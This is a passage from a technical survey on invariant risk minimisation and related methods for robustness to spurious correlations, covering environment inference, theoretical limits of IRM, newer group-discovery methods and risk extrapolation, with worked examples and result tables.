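They prove that if the reference model uses only the spurious feature, the most damaging split puts the examples where that feature agrees with the label in one environment and the rest in the other. In the two-bit example, these environments have b = 0 and b = 1, which lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Their hull contains every possible value of b, so either learner can work in the third step.

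On Colored MNIST, IRM reached a test accuracy of 68.4% with inferred environments and 65.5% with the original ones, a gap about the size of the spread between runs. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 60.3% with pooled training, 78.7% with group DRO using inferred environments, and 84.6% with true group labels. The corresponding figures on CivilComments were 61.6%, 67.0% and 69.8%, but Creager and colleagues tuned the methods there using group labels on validation data.

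The method relies on the reference model having learned the wrong feature. Creager and colleagues tested this by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. Colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the training images on average, so when label noise is well below 15%, shape predicts the label better and the reference model learns shape. The inferred environments then make shape look unstable. With label noise below 10%, pooled training did well and environment inference failed. Environment inference worked at every noise level when they programmed the reference model to use only colour.

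### Why the pooled data are not enough

A better algorithm cannot remove this weakness. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show why with the pooled data from the original two-bit example, in which X₁ is right 75% of the time, X₂ is right 85% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two different processes produce exactly these data:

- X₁ is right 75% of the time in both environments, while X₂ is right 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other.
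- X₂ is right 85% of the time in both environments, while X₁ is right 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other.

The stable feature is X₁ in the first process and X₂ in the second. Without environment labels, any learner gets the same data in both cases and returns the same rule, so it must fail in at least one. Lin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the invariant features are the direct causes of Y. For any process with spurious features, another process generates the same pooled distribution but has a different set of invariant features, including some that were spurious in the first.

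They also built an image dataset, MCOLOR, that follows the second process, with colour as the stable feature and shape as the spurious one. The table gives test accuracy in per cent when the spurious feature's correlation with the label is reversed.

| Method | Environment labels | Colored MNIST (shape is stable) | MCOLOR (colour is stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2 | 17.8 |
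| IRM | Yes | 66.4 | 84.7 |
| Pooled, stable feature only | No | 72.1 | 85.0 |

Environment inference discards colour in both datasets, which is correct in one but a serious mistake in the other. By the calculation above, group DRO with groups based on label and colour would also discard colour in both, as would balancing those groups. Choosing colour as the attribute already assumes that it is spurious. Using source labels doesn't require that assumption, and IRM used them to find the right feature in both datasets.

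As a compromise, Lin and colleagues propose inferring environments from extra information recorded with each example, such as its time or location. Under some further assumptions, they prove that their method finds the invariant features if two conditions hold, and that it can fail otherwise. First, the extra information must add no information about Y once the invariant features are known. Second, for each spurious feature, some division of the examples based on the extra information must make the feature's relationship with Y vary. Creager and colleagues' method violates the first condition because it can use the labels and assign each example to any environment. An algorithm with that freedom could put all the cows in one environment and all the camels in the other, and then even the animal's shape would look unstable.

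The method's accuracy depends on the choice of extra information. Lin and colleagues' method, trained on satellite data from outside Africa, classified land cover in Africa with 66.1% accuracy when the extra information was location and 62.5% when it was climate, compared with 58.3% for pooled training. Climate helps to predict land cover directly, so it breaks the first condition. In a task on smiling faces where gender was the spurious attribute, the method's worst-case test accuracy was 47.6% with one other facial attribute as extra information, no better than pooled training. It rose to 67.3% with seven attributes. IRM with the gender labels reached 75.0%.

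Dividing training data by time can help even when the division is crude. Meinshausen and Bühlmann forecast minute-by-minute changes in the euro–dollar exchange rate from 60 inputs. They split the training period more or less arbitrarily into three equal blocks. Pooled regression did much worse on later data than in training, despite having more than half a million training observations, while their maximin estimator performed about equally well in both periods.

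### Newer methods for unknown groups

Methods for finding groups without labels have continued to appear in 2025 and 2026. Given the impossibility result, it is useful to ask what each one assumes in place of labels.

In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) assume that a network learns the spurious feature first. They sort examples into "easy" and "hard" branches according to whether this first-stage network classifies them correctly, and keep the branches in the final model. If the background matches the bird in 95% of images and the first-stage network's predictions follow the background 98% of the time, 72% of its errors come from the minority groups, the 5% of images where the background and bird don't match. But if its predictions followed the background only half the time, minority examples would make up just 5% of the errors, the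 same share as in the data. In their experiments, 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men ended up in hard branches.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, assumes that a fully trained network memorises the examples that its general rule gets wrong, and that its predictions on those examples change easily. Kumar therefore blurs each training image and flags it if the predicted class changes. On Waterbirds, this flagged about 70% of the minority images, but only 7% of landbirds on land and 4% of waterbirds on water. The majority groups are so large that most of the 462 flagged images still came from them. Balancing the data with these flags nevertheless raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% using true group labels. These results come from one training run on one dataset, with one amount of blur.

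The simplest version of the method in *Robust Mixture Models for Algorithmic Fairness Under Latent Heterogeneity* (2025) assumes that the data come from several hidden groups, each with its own linear relationship. It estimates those relationships and then builds a predictor for the worst mixture of them. The guarantee therefore covers mixtures of the estimated groups, which may differ from the real ones.

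Estimated groups can be quite wrong. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested SpRAy, a method that clusters maps of the image regions behind a network's decisions. Its labels for minority groups were sometimes only 20% accurate, and correction methods usually did worse with them than with true labels. Słowik and Bottou recommend also looking for missed groups after training, by deploying the system experimentally, inspecting the examples it handles worst, and adding any vulnerable group they reveal to the training data.

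## When do the training environments reveal the right invariance?

IRM requires features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. If there are too few environments, or they differ in too few ways, spurious features can also meet this condition. Spurious features usually lower the training risk, so IRM then selects them over features that would keep working in other environments.

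### Linear general position

Arjovsky and colleagues give a sufficient condition for linear models. They assume Y is a linear function of some hidden variables Z₁ plus noise ε that is independent of Z₁. The learner observes d inputs X, each a linear combination of Z₁ and further variables Z₂, which may depend on ε in any way. Some linear predictor v\* then recovers the contribution of Z₁ to Y exactly. A linear representation Φ is a matrix, and its rank r is the number of independent features it keeps.

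Suppose that a predictor v, built on Φ, passes the invariance test in every training environment. For squared error, this means that Φ turns the following vector into zero in each environment:

$$q_e = \mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top](v - v^*) - \mathbb{E}_e[X\varepsilon]$$

This vector is half the gradient of the risk at v. A matrix of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space of vectors to zero. If the vectors from the different environments span more than d − r dimensions whenever v differs from v\*, no wrong predictor can pass. Environments lie in *linear general position* of degree r if they have this property and there are more than d − r + d/r of them.

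The transfer theorem follows from this argument. If the training environments lie in linear general position of degree r, a representation of rank r that gives an invariant predictor across them also gives one in every other environment that satisfies the assumptions. Splitting one dataset into two random halves does not help, because both halves produce the same vector. But the covariance matrices that violate general position form a set of measure zero, so enough randomly generated environments would almost always satisfy it.

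The difficulty is that the theorem needs many environments. With 100 inputs, it needs more than 199 for a representation that keeps one feature, more than 100 for one that keeps ten, and more than 52 for one that keeps fifty. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic because two environments are often enough in practice.

The three-equation example shows that the condition is not necessary. With two inputs, a one-feature representation needs more than three environments, but IRM found X₁ with two. Adding environments with other values of σ² would never satisfy the condition. The feature 2X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with Y at every σ², so predicting zero from it passes the invariance test in all of them. That predictor would fail the test if an intervention cut the link between Y and X₂. IRM rejects it only because X₁ gives a lower training risk.

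### More spurious features than environments

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the transfer theorem doesn't link the rank of Φ to anything IRM minimises, and doesn't cover the case of too few environments. They get a sharper answer from a more specific model. The label Y is 1 or −1, with the same probabilities in every environment. Given the label, the invariant features are Gaussian with mean Yμ_c and the same variance in every environment. The d_s spurious features have mean Yμ_e and variance σ_e², which both change with the environment. The learner has unlimited data but observes only a transformation of the invariant and spurious features together.

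If the transformation is linear, the result depends on the number of environments. With more than d_s environments, and barring degenerate cases, every useful linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint does not use the spurious features. With d_s or fewer environments whose mean vectors μ_e are linearly independent, some predictor that uses spurious features satisfies the constraint and has a lower training risk than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features.

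An example shows how these features pass the test. Let C be an invariant feature with mean Y, and let A and B be spurious features. In the first environment, A has mean 2Y and B has mean Y. The means are swapped in the second. All three features have variance 1 given the label, and both labels are equally common. The best coefficient for a single Gaussian feature is twice its mean at Y = 1, divided by its variance. The last column adds a third environment, where A has mean 2Y and B has mean −Y.

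| Feature | First environment | Second environment | Possible third environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| A + B | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Neither A nor B is stable, but their sum has the same relationship with the label in both training environments, so it passes even the full test with an unrestricted classifier. The sum alone classifies 98% of the training cases correctly, compared with 84% for C, and the best rule that combines the sum with C reaches 99%. If the signs of both spurious means reverse, the combined rule is right only 7% of the time. The sum would fail the test if the third environment were included, and no other combination of A and B would pass in all three.

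In this model, the best rule based only on spurious features can therefore outperform the invariant rule and still pass the test. In toy calculations, Rosenfeld and colleagues find that such rules typically keep passing until the number of environments approaches the number of spurious features minus the number of invariant ones.

With 10 invariant and 90 spurious features, their threshold is more than 90 environments. The transfer theorem requires more than 100 for a representation that keeps the ten invariant features. Neither number is realistic for images from a handful of hospitals. The three-equation and two-bit examples meet the threshold because they have one spurious feature and two environments. This may partly explain why IRM looks much better in small examples than these theorems suggest.

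### Nonlinear predictors that look invariant

For nonlinear representations, Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that each additional environment would again rule out some wrong predictors, but they could not formulate a suitable version of general position. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that the penalised form of IRM can fail badly here. They construct a predictor in three steps:

1. Draw a ball around each class mean of the spurious features in each training environment, large enough to contain almost all the data.
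2. Inside the balls, output only the invariant features.
3. Outside the balls, output all the features, and apply the coefficients that pooled training would choose.

On the training data, this predictor is almost identical to the invariant one. Suppose there are 1,000 spurious features with variance 1. Most examples are then about 32 units from their class mean, and balls with a radius of 39 miss fewer than three examples in a hundred trillion, too few to show up in any realistic dataset. The invariance penalty is proportional to the square of this fraction, up to factors that depend on the dimension and the means.

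In an environment whose means are far enough from all the training means, almost every example falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like one trained on the pooled data. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, it misclassifies at least about 97% of the examples.

This is an existence proof and does not imply that gradient descent would find such a predictor. Kamath and colleagues also point out that the construction relies on training environments that barely overlap, so the representation can in effect memorise them. The construction would not work if the training environments covered the whole space of possible environments. But Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that pooled or robust training would then work just as well as IRM, leaving little reason to use it.

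### What the IRMv1 penalty misses

Even with enough environments, IRMv1 can select the wrong rule because it tests only whether rescaling the predictions would lower the risk. Kamath and colleagues show this with the two-bit example. They make X₁ wrong 10% of the time in every environment, and X₂ wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so X₁ is now the more reliable input in both.

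The table compares pooled training, IRM with an unrestricted classifier, and the linear version of IRM, which enforces IRMv1's condition exactly. The predictions are for X₁ = 1, and the last three columns give the loss when X₂ is wrong 20%, 25% and 90% of the time.

| Rule | Prediction if X₂ = 1 | Prediction if X₂ = −1 | Loss at 20% | Loss at 25% | Loss at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
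| Unrestricted IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The linear version relies on X₂ more than pooled training does and has the highest loss when X₂ becomes unreliable. Raising the penalty weight λ makes this worse because it moves the IRMv1 solution from the pooled rule towards the linear one.

The linear rule passes the test because two errors cancel. In the 20% environment, Y averages 0.946 when both inputs are 1, so the prediction of 0.956 is slightly too high. When X₁ is 1 and X₂ is −1, Y averages 0.385, so the prediction of 0.294 is too low. Shrinking all the predictions would correct the first error but worsen the second by an equal amount. Unrestricted IRM would detect both errors because it checks each predicted value separately.

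More environments do not necessarily help. For a rule that predicts p when both inputs are 1 and q when only X₁ is 1, with the signs reversed when both inputs flip, the linear condition is

$$(0.9-0.8b)\,p^2 + (0.1+0.8b)\,q^2 = (0.9-b)\,p + (b-0.1)\,q,$$

where b is the probability that X₂ is wrong. Both sides are linear in b, so a rule that meets the condition at two values of b meets it at all of them. Four rules of this form do so. One always predicts zero, one is the invariant rule, one is the linear rule in the table, and the last uses X₂ with its sign reversed.

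IRM chooses among these four by training risk. The linear rule's loss is about 0.085 + 0.331b, which is below the invariant rule's 0.18 when b is below about 0.288. Adding environments with b below 0.28 therefore doesn't change the choice, no matter how many are added. The linear version selects the invariant rule only if the average b across the training environments is between about 0.29 and 0.71.

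All three rules in the table follow the sign of X₁, so they make the same decisions and are wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The failure affects only their confidence. Solving the same equations for other error rates shows that the two extra rules exist only if X₁ is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time. In the original example X₁ was wrong 25% of the time, so the linear version did not fail this way there.

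Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on a Colored MNIST dataset with the new error rates. IRMv1 lost its advantage over pooled training, but the two had about the same test loss, whereas the exact solutions suggest that IRMv1 would do worse. IRMv1 fell behind more clearly in networks that processed shape and colour separately.

Huh and Baidya (2022), in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, require the average product of the prediction and Y to be the same in all environments, rather than checking each environment separately. In a linear model, this condition is linear in the weights, so the search has a single minimum. They prove that more than d_s environments in general position are enough to remove every spurious feature, without assuming Gaussian features or binary labels.

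Their test rejects the misleading rule in the two-bit counterexample and leads to the invariant one. But it assumes that the joint behaviour of Y and the invariant features does not change between environments. In the three-equation example, the average product of X₁ and Y is σ², which doubles between the training environments. The test therefore rejects X₁, and the best rule that passes always predicts zero.

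### Invariance across a family of environments

The two-bit environments form a family with one parameter, b. Kamath and colleagues ask when invariance in a few members of such a family implies invariance in all of them. A distribution that changes continuously with the parameter does not guarantee this. They construct a family whose parameter ranges from 0 to 1, in which training on every environment below 1/4 does not reveal the right invariance because the distribution changes differently at higher values.

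The result is much better if the family is *analytic*, meaning that each probability is given by a power series near every parameter value. An analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. So if a representation is not invariant across the family, almost any second environment will reveal a difference. When the inputs and labels have finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for IRM with an unrestricted classifier. For the linear version, Kamath and colleagues' proof requires a set of training environments with positive measure, and therefore infinitely many environments.

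Even when IRM finds all the right invariances, it can also select a poor one. In one example, both X₁ and X₂ have a stable relationship with Y, but no invariant rule can use both. The rule based on X₁ has a loss of 0.47 everywhere. The rule based on X₂ has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between −1/6 and 1/3. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM selects the X₂ rule, whose worst loss approaches 0.50, the loss from always predicting zero.

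All these results assume that the learner knows the exact distributions. With finite samples, estimated relationships differ slightly between environments even for an invariant feature, so exact constraints may leave no useful predictor. Kamath and colleagues illustrate this with three environments in which X₁ is wrong 25% of the time and X₂ is wrong 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. The linear version finds the invariant rule. But if X₁'s error rates change to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, and X₂'s change by similar amounts, the linear version always predicts zero. IRMv1 with a moderate penalty weight λ tolerates such differences, but with a very large λ it can also end up always predicting zero. The penalty weight should therefore grow with the amount of data, but there is no established rule for how fast.

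### When invariance can improve on pooled training

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, calculate how much data IRM needs if it tolerates a penalty of up to ε. They first consider covariate shift and assume that every environment covers the same range of inputs. Pooled training and IRM then converge to the same predictor. To come within ν of the lowest risk with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have

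$$n_{pooled} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|H|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{IRM} = \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{4|H|}{\delta}$$

examples, where L is a bound on the loss and |H| is the number of candidate predictors. The second formula applies when |H| is large. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, IRM's bound is only 4% higher, so IRM gains nothing and costs little.

The two methods differ when some inputs are effects of Y or share a hidden cause with it, because pooled training uses those inputs no matter how much data it has. For linear and polynomial models with sufficiently diverse environments, Ahuja and colleagues prove that IRM comes within √ε of the right coefficients with a number of examples proportional to 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore requires 16 times as many examples. For polynomials of degree p in n inputs, the number of environments must also grow in proportion to nᵖ.

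They tested this on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images. In the covariate-shift version, they left the labels correct and selected images so that colour usually matched the label, and IRM and pooled training performed about equally. IRM did better when colour was an effect of the label, when the two shared a hidden cause, and when both were true. With only a hidden cause, however, IRM's error rate was 45%, which is barely better than guessing, compared with 70% for pooled training.

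### When the invariant features determine the label

The covariate-shift version resembles ordinary image labelling. People label a picture of an animal by looking at the animal, so once its shape is known, the background adds no information about the label. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) calls invariant features like this shape *fully informative*. In the original Colored MNIST, shape is only partially informative, because colour contains information about the flipped labels that shape does not.

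With fully informative features, the invariance test may not rule out anything. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when a bit X₁ is 1, and a second bit X₂ usually equals X₁. A rule that predicts 1 when X₁ + 0.5X₂ exceeds 0.75 makes no errors on any combination of the two bits. Under a loss that counts errors, this rule is optimal in every environment where both inputs are bits, so even infinitely many such environments would not exclude it. But if X₂ equals 3 in a new environment, the rule predicts 1 regardless of X₁. IRM may therefore have no advantage on the cows and camels problem that motivated it.

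Classification is harder than regression outside the training range. Data from a limited range can determine a straight line, but when there is a gap between two classes, many slightly tilted linear boundaries fit the data. Ahuja and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error if the invariant features can take values where these boundaries disagree. Pooled training and IRM can still fail when only the spurious features leave their training range.

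Their remedy is an *information bottleneck*, which, among accurate predictors, selects the one whose output carries the least information. If X₂ equals X₁ 90% of the time, keeping both takes about 1.47 bits, whereas keeping only X₁ takes 1. The bottleneck therefore favours X₁. In practice, they add a penalty on the variance of the network's output to the IRMv1 objective.

The bottleneck alone can select the wrong features when the invariant features are more complex than the spurious one. If the label depends on two independent bits and some noise, and a single spurious bit predicts it better, the bottleneck selects the spurious bit, and invariance is needed to exclude it. For linear models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that combining the bottleneck with invariance works with both kinds of features, provided that the invariant features stay in range for classification and there are enough diverse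 environments for regression.

They tested the methods on the benchmark that includes the simplified cows and camels problem. The table gives percentage error rates for that problem, where the invariant features are fully informative, and for another classification problem, where they are partially informative.

| Invariant features | Environments | Pooled | Bottleneck | IRMv1 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
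| Fully informative | 3 | 42 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| Fully informative | 6 | 37 | 2 | 46 | 43 |
| Partially informative | 3 | 48 | 49 | 48 | 48 |
| Partially informative | 6 | 33 | 26 | 14 | 19 |

The results mostly agree with the theory. Doubling the number of environments helped IRMv1 a lot in the second problem but not at all in the first. The theory does not predict the combination's poor result of 43% with six environments. Ahuja and colleagues suggest better tuning to address a similar gap on an image dataset, but tuning is difficult for users who do not know which kind of features they have.

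The bottleneck also speeds up training. In the two-bit example, gradient descent eventually learns to ignore the spurious bit without the bottleneck, but very slowly. By the time training with the bottleneck has reduced the ratio of the spurious weight to the invariant weight to 0.001, the ratio under pooled training is still at least 0.09.

### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM compares environments by only one property, the average of Y given the features. Methods that use more properties can work with fewer environments. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) uses the covariances of the features within each class. The paper adds random variation to the spurious covariances in Rosenfeld's model and shows that pooled training and IRM can still fail with d_s or fewer environments.

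Their own method splits the environments into small groups and uses a new group in each round. It keeps the largest set of feature combinations whose covariances within each class match across that group, which removes a constant fraction of the remaining spurious directions. If each round halved them, ten rounds would reduce 1,000 directions to about one. The number of environments needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of d_s.

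The proof requires a new group each time. A misleading combination may match across one group by coincidence, as A + B did in the earlier example, but it is unlikely to match across the next. The method also requires knowing the number of invariant features in advance.

*Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (2022) estimates the invariant directions from the mean of each class. In Rosenfeld's model, these means move between environments only along spurious directions. With d_s + 1 environments, the movements can cover all d_s spurious directions, and the method keeps the remaining directions. A second version uses covariances, which can differ in every spurious direction at once, so it needs only a constant number of environments. Both versions can be applied to the features of an existing network without training a new one, and they improved worst-case accuracy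 on three image and text datasets.

With more classes, each environment provides more class means. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang and Balasubramaniam, 2023) extends the first version to k classes and reduces the number of environments needed to about d_s/k + 1, where d_s is the number of spurious features. For 90 spurious features and ten classes, that is 10 environments instead of 91.

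This reduction in the number of environments depends on a stronger assumption than IRM's. The invariant features must have the same mean or covariance within each class in every environment, which fails when the mix within a class changes, as in the earlier example with digits. Chen and colleagues mention that a simple algorithm could also solve their model with a constant number of environments, but they reject it as extremely brittle because it depends on the model's exact form.

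### Selecting variables instead of combinations

The threshold is d_s environments because the learner may use any linear combination of its inputs, including combinations like A + B whose instabilities cancel. If the invariant predictor uses only some of the observed variables, the learner can compare subsets of variables instead. In the earlier example, the best coefficients change between the two environments for A alone, for B alone, and for A and B together with separate coefficients, so two environments are enough to exclude both variables.

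*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan and colleagues, 2023) uses this in its estimator, EILLS, which minimizes the pooled squared error plus a penalty for violations of invariance. As Gu and colleagues explain, EILLS identifies the invariant coefficients if every subset of variables that contains a harmful spurious variable (one that helps to predict the noise in Y) has different best coefficients in at least two environments. A fixed number of environments can meet this condition, and the error then shrinks with more data as fast as in ordinary linear regression.

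EILLS is also less conservative than invariant causal prediction. With unlimited data, it keeps all the invariant variables. It may also keep a variable that Y causes if no intervention in training has changed that variable's relationship with Y, so the variables it keeps are not necessarily all causes of Y.

*Multi-environment Invariance Learning with Missing Data* (Jia and Bradic, 2026) extends EILLS to environments where some values of Y are missing. Its method fills in the missing values with a prediction model and uses the known values to correct for that model's bias. In simulations and an application to bicycle rentals, this lowered the prediction error as long as the bias was moderate.

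But the guarantee for EILLS applies only to the global minimum of its objective, and the known method for finding that minimum takes time exponential in the number of variables. Gu and colleagues' hardness result, mentioned earlier for invariant causal prediction, suggests that this is unavoidable in general, because the problem remains NP-hard even when the two environments satisfy the condition above and so identify the right answer.

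The proof translates logical puzzles into regression problems. The task in each puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. The corresponding regression problem has an invariant set of variables exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a fast method for finding invariant sets would solve these puzzles quickly.

Gu and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no fast algorithm for invariant prediction can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error in the worst case. In ordinary regression with many irrelevant variables, by contrast, a fast method can still predict well even though finding the exact set of relevant variables is hard. Two environments can therefore contain enough information to determine the right predictor even when there is no practical way to find it.

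Gu and colleagues propose a faster estimator for easier cases. It measures how much each variable could make the predictions vary between environments, then penalises that variable's coefficient accordingly in a pooled regression. A setting k controls how much computation goes into these measurements. If the relationships among the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, a small k is enough to recover the causal coefficients. With the largest k, the estimator needs no more assumptions than EILLS, but it is no longer fast.

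### How the penalties remove spurious features

Suppose the environments are diverse enough and the optimiser works. How a method treats a spurious feature still depends on the mathematical form of its penalty. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse this with methods from the physics of phase transitions. In their simplest model, a feature passes through two layers with weights w and θ, so its effect on the prediction is β = wθ. Its size after training is

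$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\{0,\; |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu + \lambda_2\gamma)}\}}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here a is the strength of the feature's relationship with Y, γ is its sensitivity to the environment, μ is the strength of the ordinary penalty on large weights, and m is the curvature of the training loss. λ₂ is the strength of an invariance penalty that is quadratic in the network's weights, and λ₄ is the strength of one that is quartic.

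The quadratic penalty can reduce β to exactly zero, but the quartic penalty only shrinks it, for any finite λ₄. For example, let μ = 0.1 and m = 1, and take a spurious feature with a = 0.8 and γ = 1. A quartic penalty with λ₄ = 9 reduces its size from 0.7 to 0.07, while a quadratic penalty removes it once λ₂ reaches 6.3. A more stable feature with a = 0.6 and γ = 0.1 is removed only when λ₂ reaches 35, so any value between 6.3 and 35 removes only the spurious feature. However, the stable feature also shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.27 at λ₂ = 10.

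Wang and colleagues find that V-REx mainly acts like the quartic penalty. IRMv1 does too at first, but its higher-order terms can make the effect of a spurious feature rise and fall as the penalty grows, or drop suddenly. This fits the three-equation example, where X₂ kept a small weight even at a very large λ. Group DRO suppresses spurious features at low strengths, but the suppression can then level off without removing them. Methods that match feature averages across environments behave like the quadratic penalty.

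Experiments with the two-layer model and with small neural networks showed the same patterns, although the changes occurred at different penalty strengths in different networks. The formula is exact only for the simplest model, and for other smooth objectives it is an approximation that holds when β is small. With 256 examples per environment instead of 8,192, the penalties began to damage stable features at lower strengths because sampling noise made those features look sensitive to the environment.

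The penalties that worked best used each feature's true sensitivity to the environment, which the experimenters knew because they had generated the data. Wang and colleagues note that a finite number of training environments does not determine these sensitivities without further assumptions about the data or its causes.

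## Can a method be made robust to shifts somewhat larger than those in training?

Robust learning protects only against mixtures of the training environments, while an invariant predictor protects against interventions of any size but has a higher risk than necessary when the shift is small. Several methods offer protection between these two extremes, each with a parameter that sets how far beyond the training environments the protection extends. Most of them assume that new shifts will go in the same directions as the shifts in the training data.

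### Negative mixture weights

Nobody can draw minus seven parts of a dataset, but anyone can multiply a risk by −7. In risk extrapolation (REx), Krueger and colleagues therefore let the mixture weights fall below zero, down to a limit λ_min. The minimax version, MM-REx, minimises

$$R_{MM}(f) = \max_{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1,\; \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{min}} \; \sum_e \lambda_e R_e(f).$$

To find the maximum, give every environment the smallest allowed weight and put everything left over on the worst one. With m training environments this gives

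$$R_{MM}(f) = (1 - m\lambda_{min})\,\max_e R_e(f) + \lambda_{min} \sum_e R_e(f).$$

When the limit λ_min is zero, the method reduces to group DRO. With two environments and a negative limit, the objective is the larger risk plus |λ_min| times the gap between the two risks. As the limit goes to minus infinity, the penalty on any gap grows without bound, and only rules with exactly equal risks remain.

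In the two-bit example, X₂ is wrong with probability b = 0.1 in one training environment and 0.2 in the other. Every probability is linear in b, so weights of −1 and 2 exactly reproduce the environment with b = −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3. The table shows the MM-REx solution for four limits, with predictions for X₁ = 1.

| Limit λ_min | Largest b covered | Prediction if X₂ = 1 | Prediction if X₂ = −1 | Risk at b = 0.1 | Risk at b = 0.2 | Risk at b = 0.9 |
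|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | −0.14 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| −1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.230 | 0.279 | 0.621 |
| −2 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.295 | 0.318 | 0.478 |
| −3 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

A limit of −1 already changes the decisions. At b = 0.3, X₂ is wrong more often than X₁, so the rule follows the sign of X₁ and, like the invariant rule, is wrong 25% of the time in every environment. Only its confidence still depends on X₂. The drawback is a higher training risk, mostly in the easier environment.

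With a lower limit of −3 on the weights, the mixtures extend to b = 0.5. The earlier argument for environments on opposite sides of 0.5 then applies, and MM-REx returns the invariant rule. Lowering the limit further does not change the solution, even at −7, the limit needed to cover b = 0.9 directly.

Some of these weights describe impossible environments. A limit of −2 also allows weights of 3 and −2, which correspond to b = −0.1, a negative probability. This does no harm here, because the rules in the table have their lowest risks at that end of the range, but it can make the optimisation much harder in other problems.

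The variance version, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_e R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(f), \dots, R_m(f)\big).$$

With β = 0, V-REx is pooled training on equal amounts of data from each environment. With two environments, V-REx penalises the squared gap between their risks, while MM-REx penalises the gap itself. A squared penalty weakens as the gap closes, so V-REx approaches the invariant rule more slowly. In the two-bit example, it reaches the second row of the table at β ≈ 123 and the third at β ≈ 436, but the fourth only as β goes to infinity. Krueger and colleagues nevertheless found V-REx simpler, more stable and more effective with neural networks.

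The timing of the penalty also matters. In their Colored MNIST runs, the best time to increase it was after the network had learned useful features but before it began to memorise the training images. A strong penalty applied too early pushes the network towards a constant prediction, which has equal risks across environments only because it ignores the input. They suggest waiting until the network starts to overfit the training environments, which a developer can detect without test data, but they tested this suggestion only on Colored MNIST.

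### When equal risks select the wrong feature

Equal risks across environments can identify the causes of Y. Krueger and colleagues prove this for linear models in which the learner observes all the causes and the interventions do not change the equation for Y or its noise. Their proof also assumes that the environments include three interventions on each input, setting it to three different values, which means 300 interventions for 100 inputs. If a rule has the wrong coefficient on some input, its risk is a quadratic function of the value to which an intervention sets that input. A quadratic takes any given value at no more than two points, so the risk cannot be equal under all three interventions.

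The three-equation example violates the condition on the noise, because the noise level s is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The only linear rule with the same risk in both environments is to output X₂, so requiring exactly equal risks selects a rule that uses only the spurious feature.

Moderate limits already move the rule in this direction. With a limit of λ_min, MM-REx chooses the best rule for s = 20 + 10|λ_min|. Robust learning gives X₂ a weight of 0.952, and MM-REx with a limit of −1 raises it to 0.968. So the change in λ_min that removed X₂ from the two-bit rule increases its weight here.

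REx works as intended for shifts in noise level, which is how the training environments differ. The rule it finds is close to the best possible at any noise level higher than those in training. But the rule does not protect against an intervention on X₂, which neither training environment contains. If independent noise of variance 1 replaces X₂ at s = 10, the rule's risk is 21, compared with 10 for the invariant rule and 20 for always predicting zero.

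If the noise in X₂ were instead the only thing that varied between environments, REx would find the causal rule, because any nonzero weight on X₂ would make the risk vary. Simulations with many variables gave consistent results. V-REx's mean squared error in the weights on the effects of Y was 0.008 when the noise in those effects varied, but 19.2 when the noise in Y varied. IRM's error in the latter case was 0.10.

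Subtracting the variance of Y from each risk does not fix this. In the three-equation example, always predicting zero makes the adjusted risks exactly equal, and no other rule that equalizes them has a lower total risk. In the simulations, subtracting this baseline did not solve the problem and worsened results in cases that V-REx had handled well.

### Changes in the frequency of inputs

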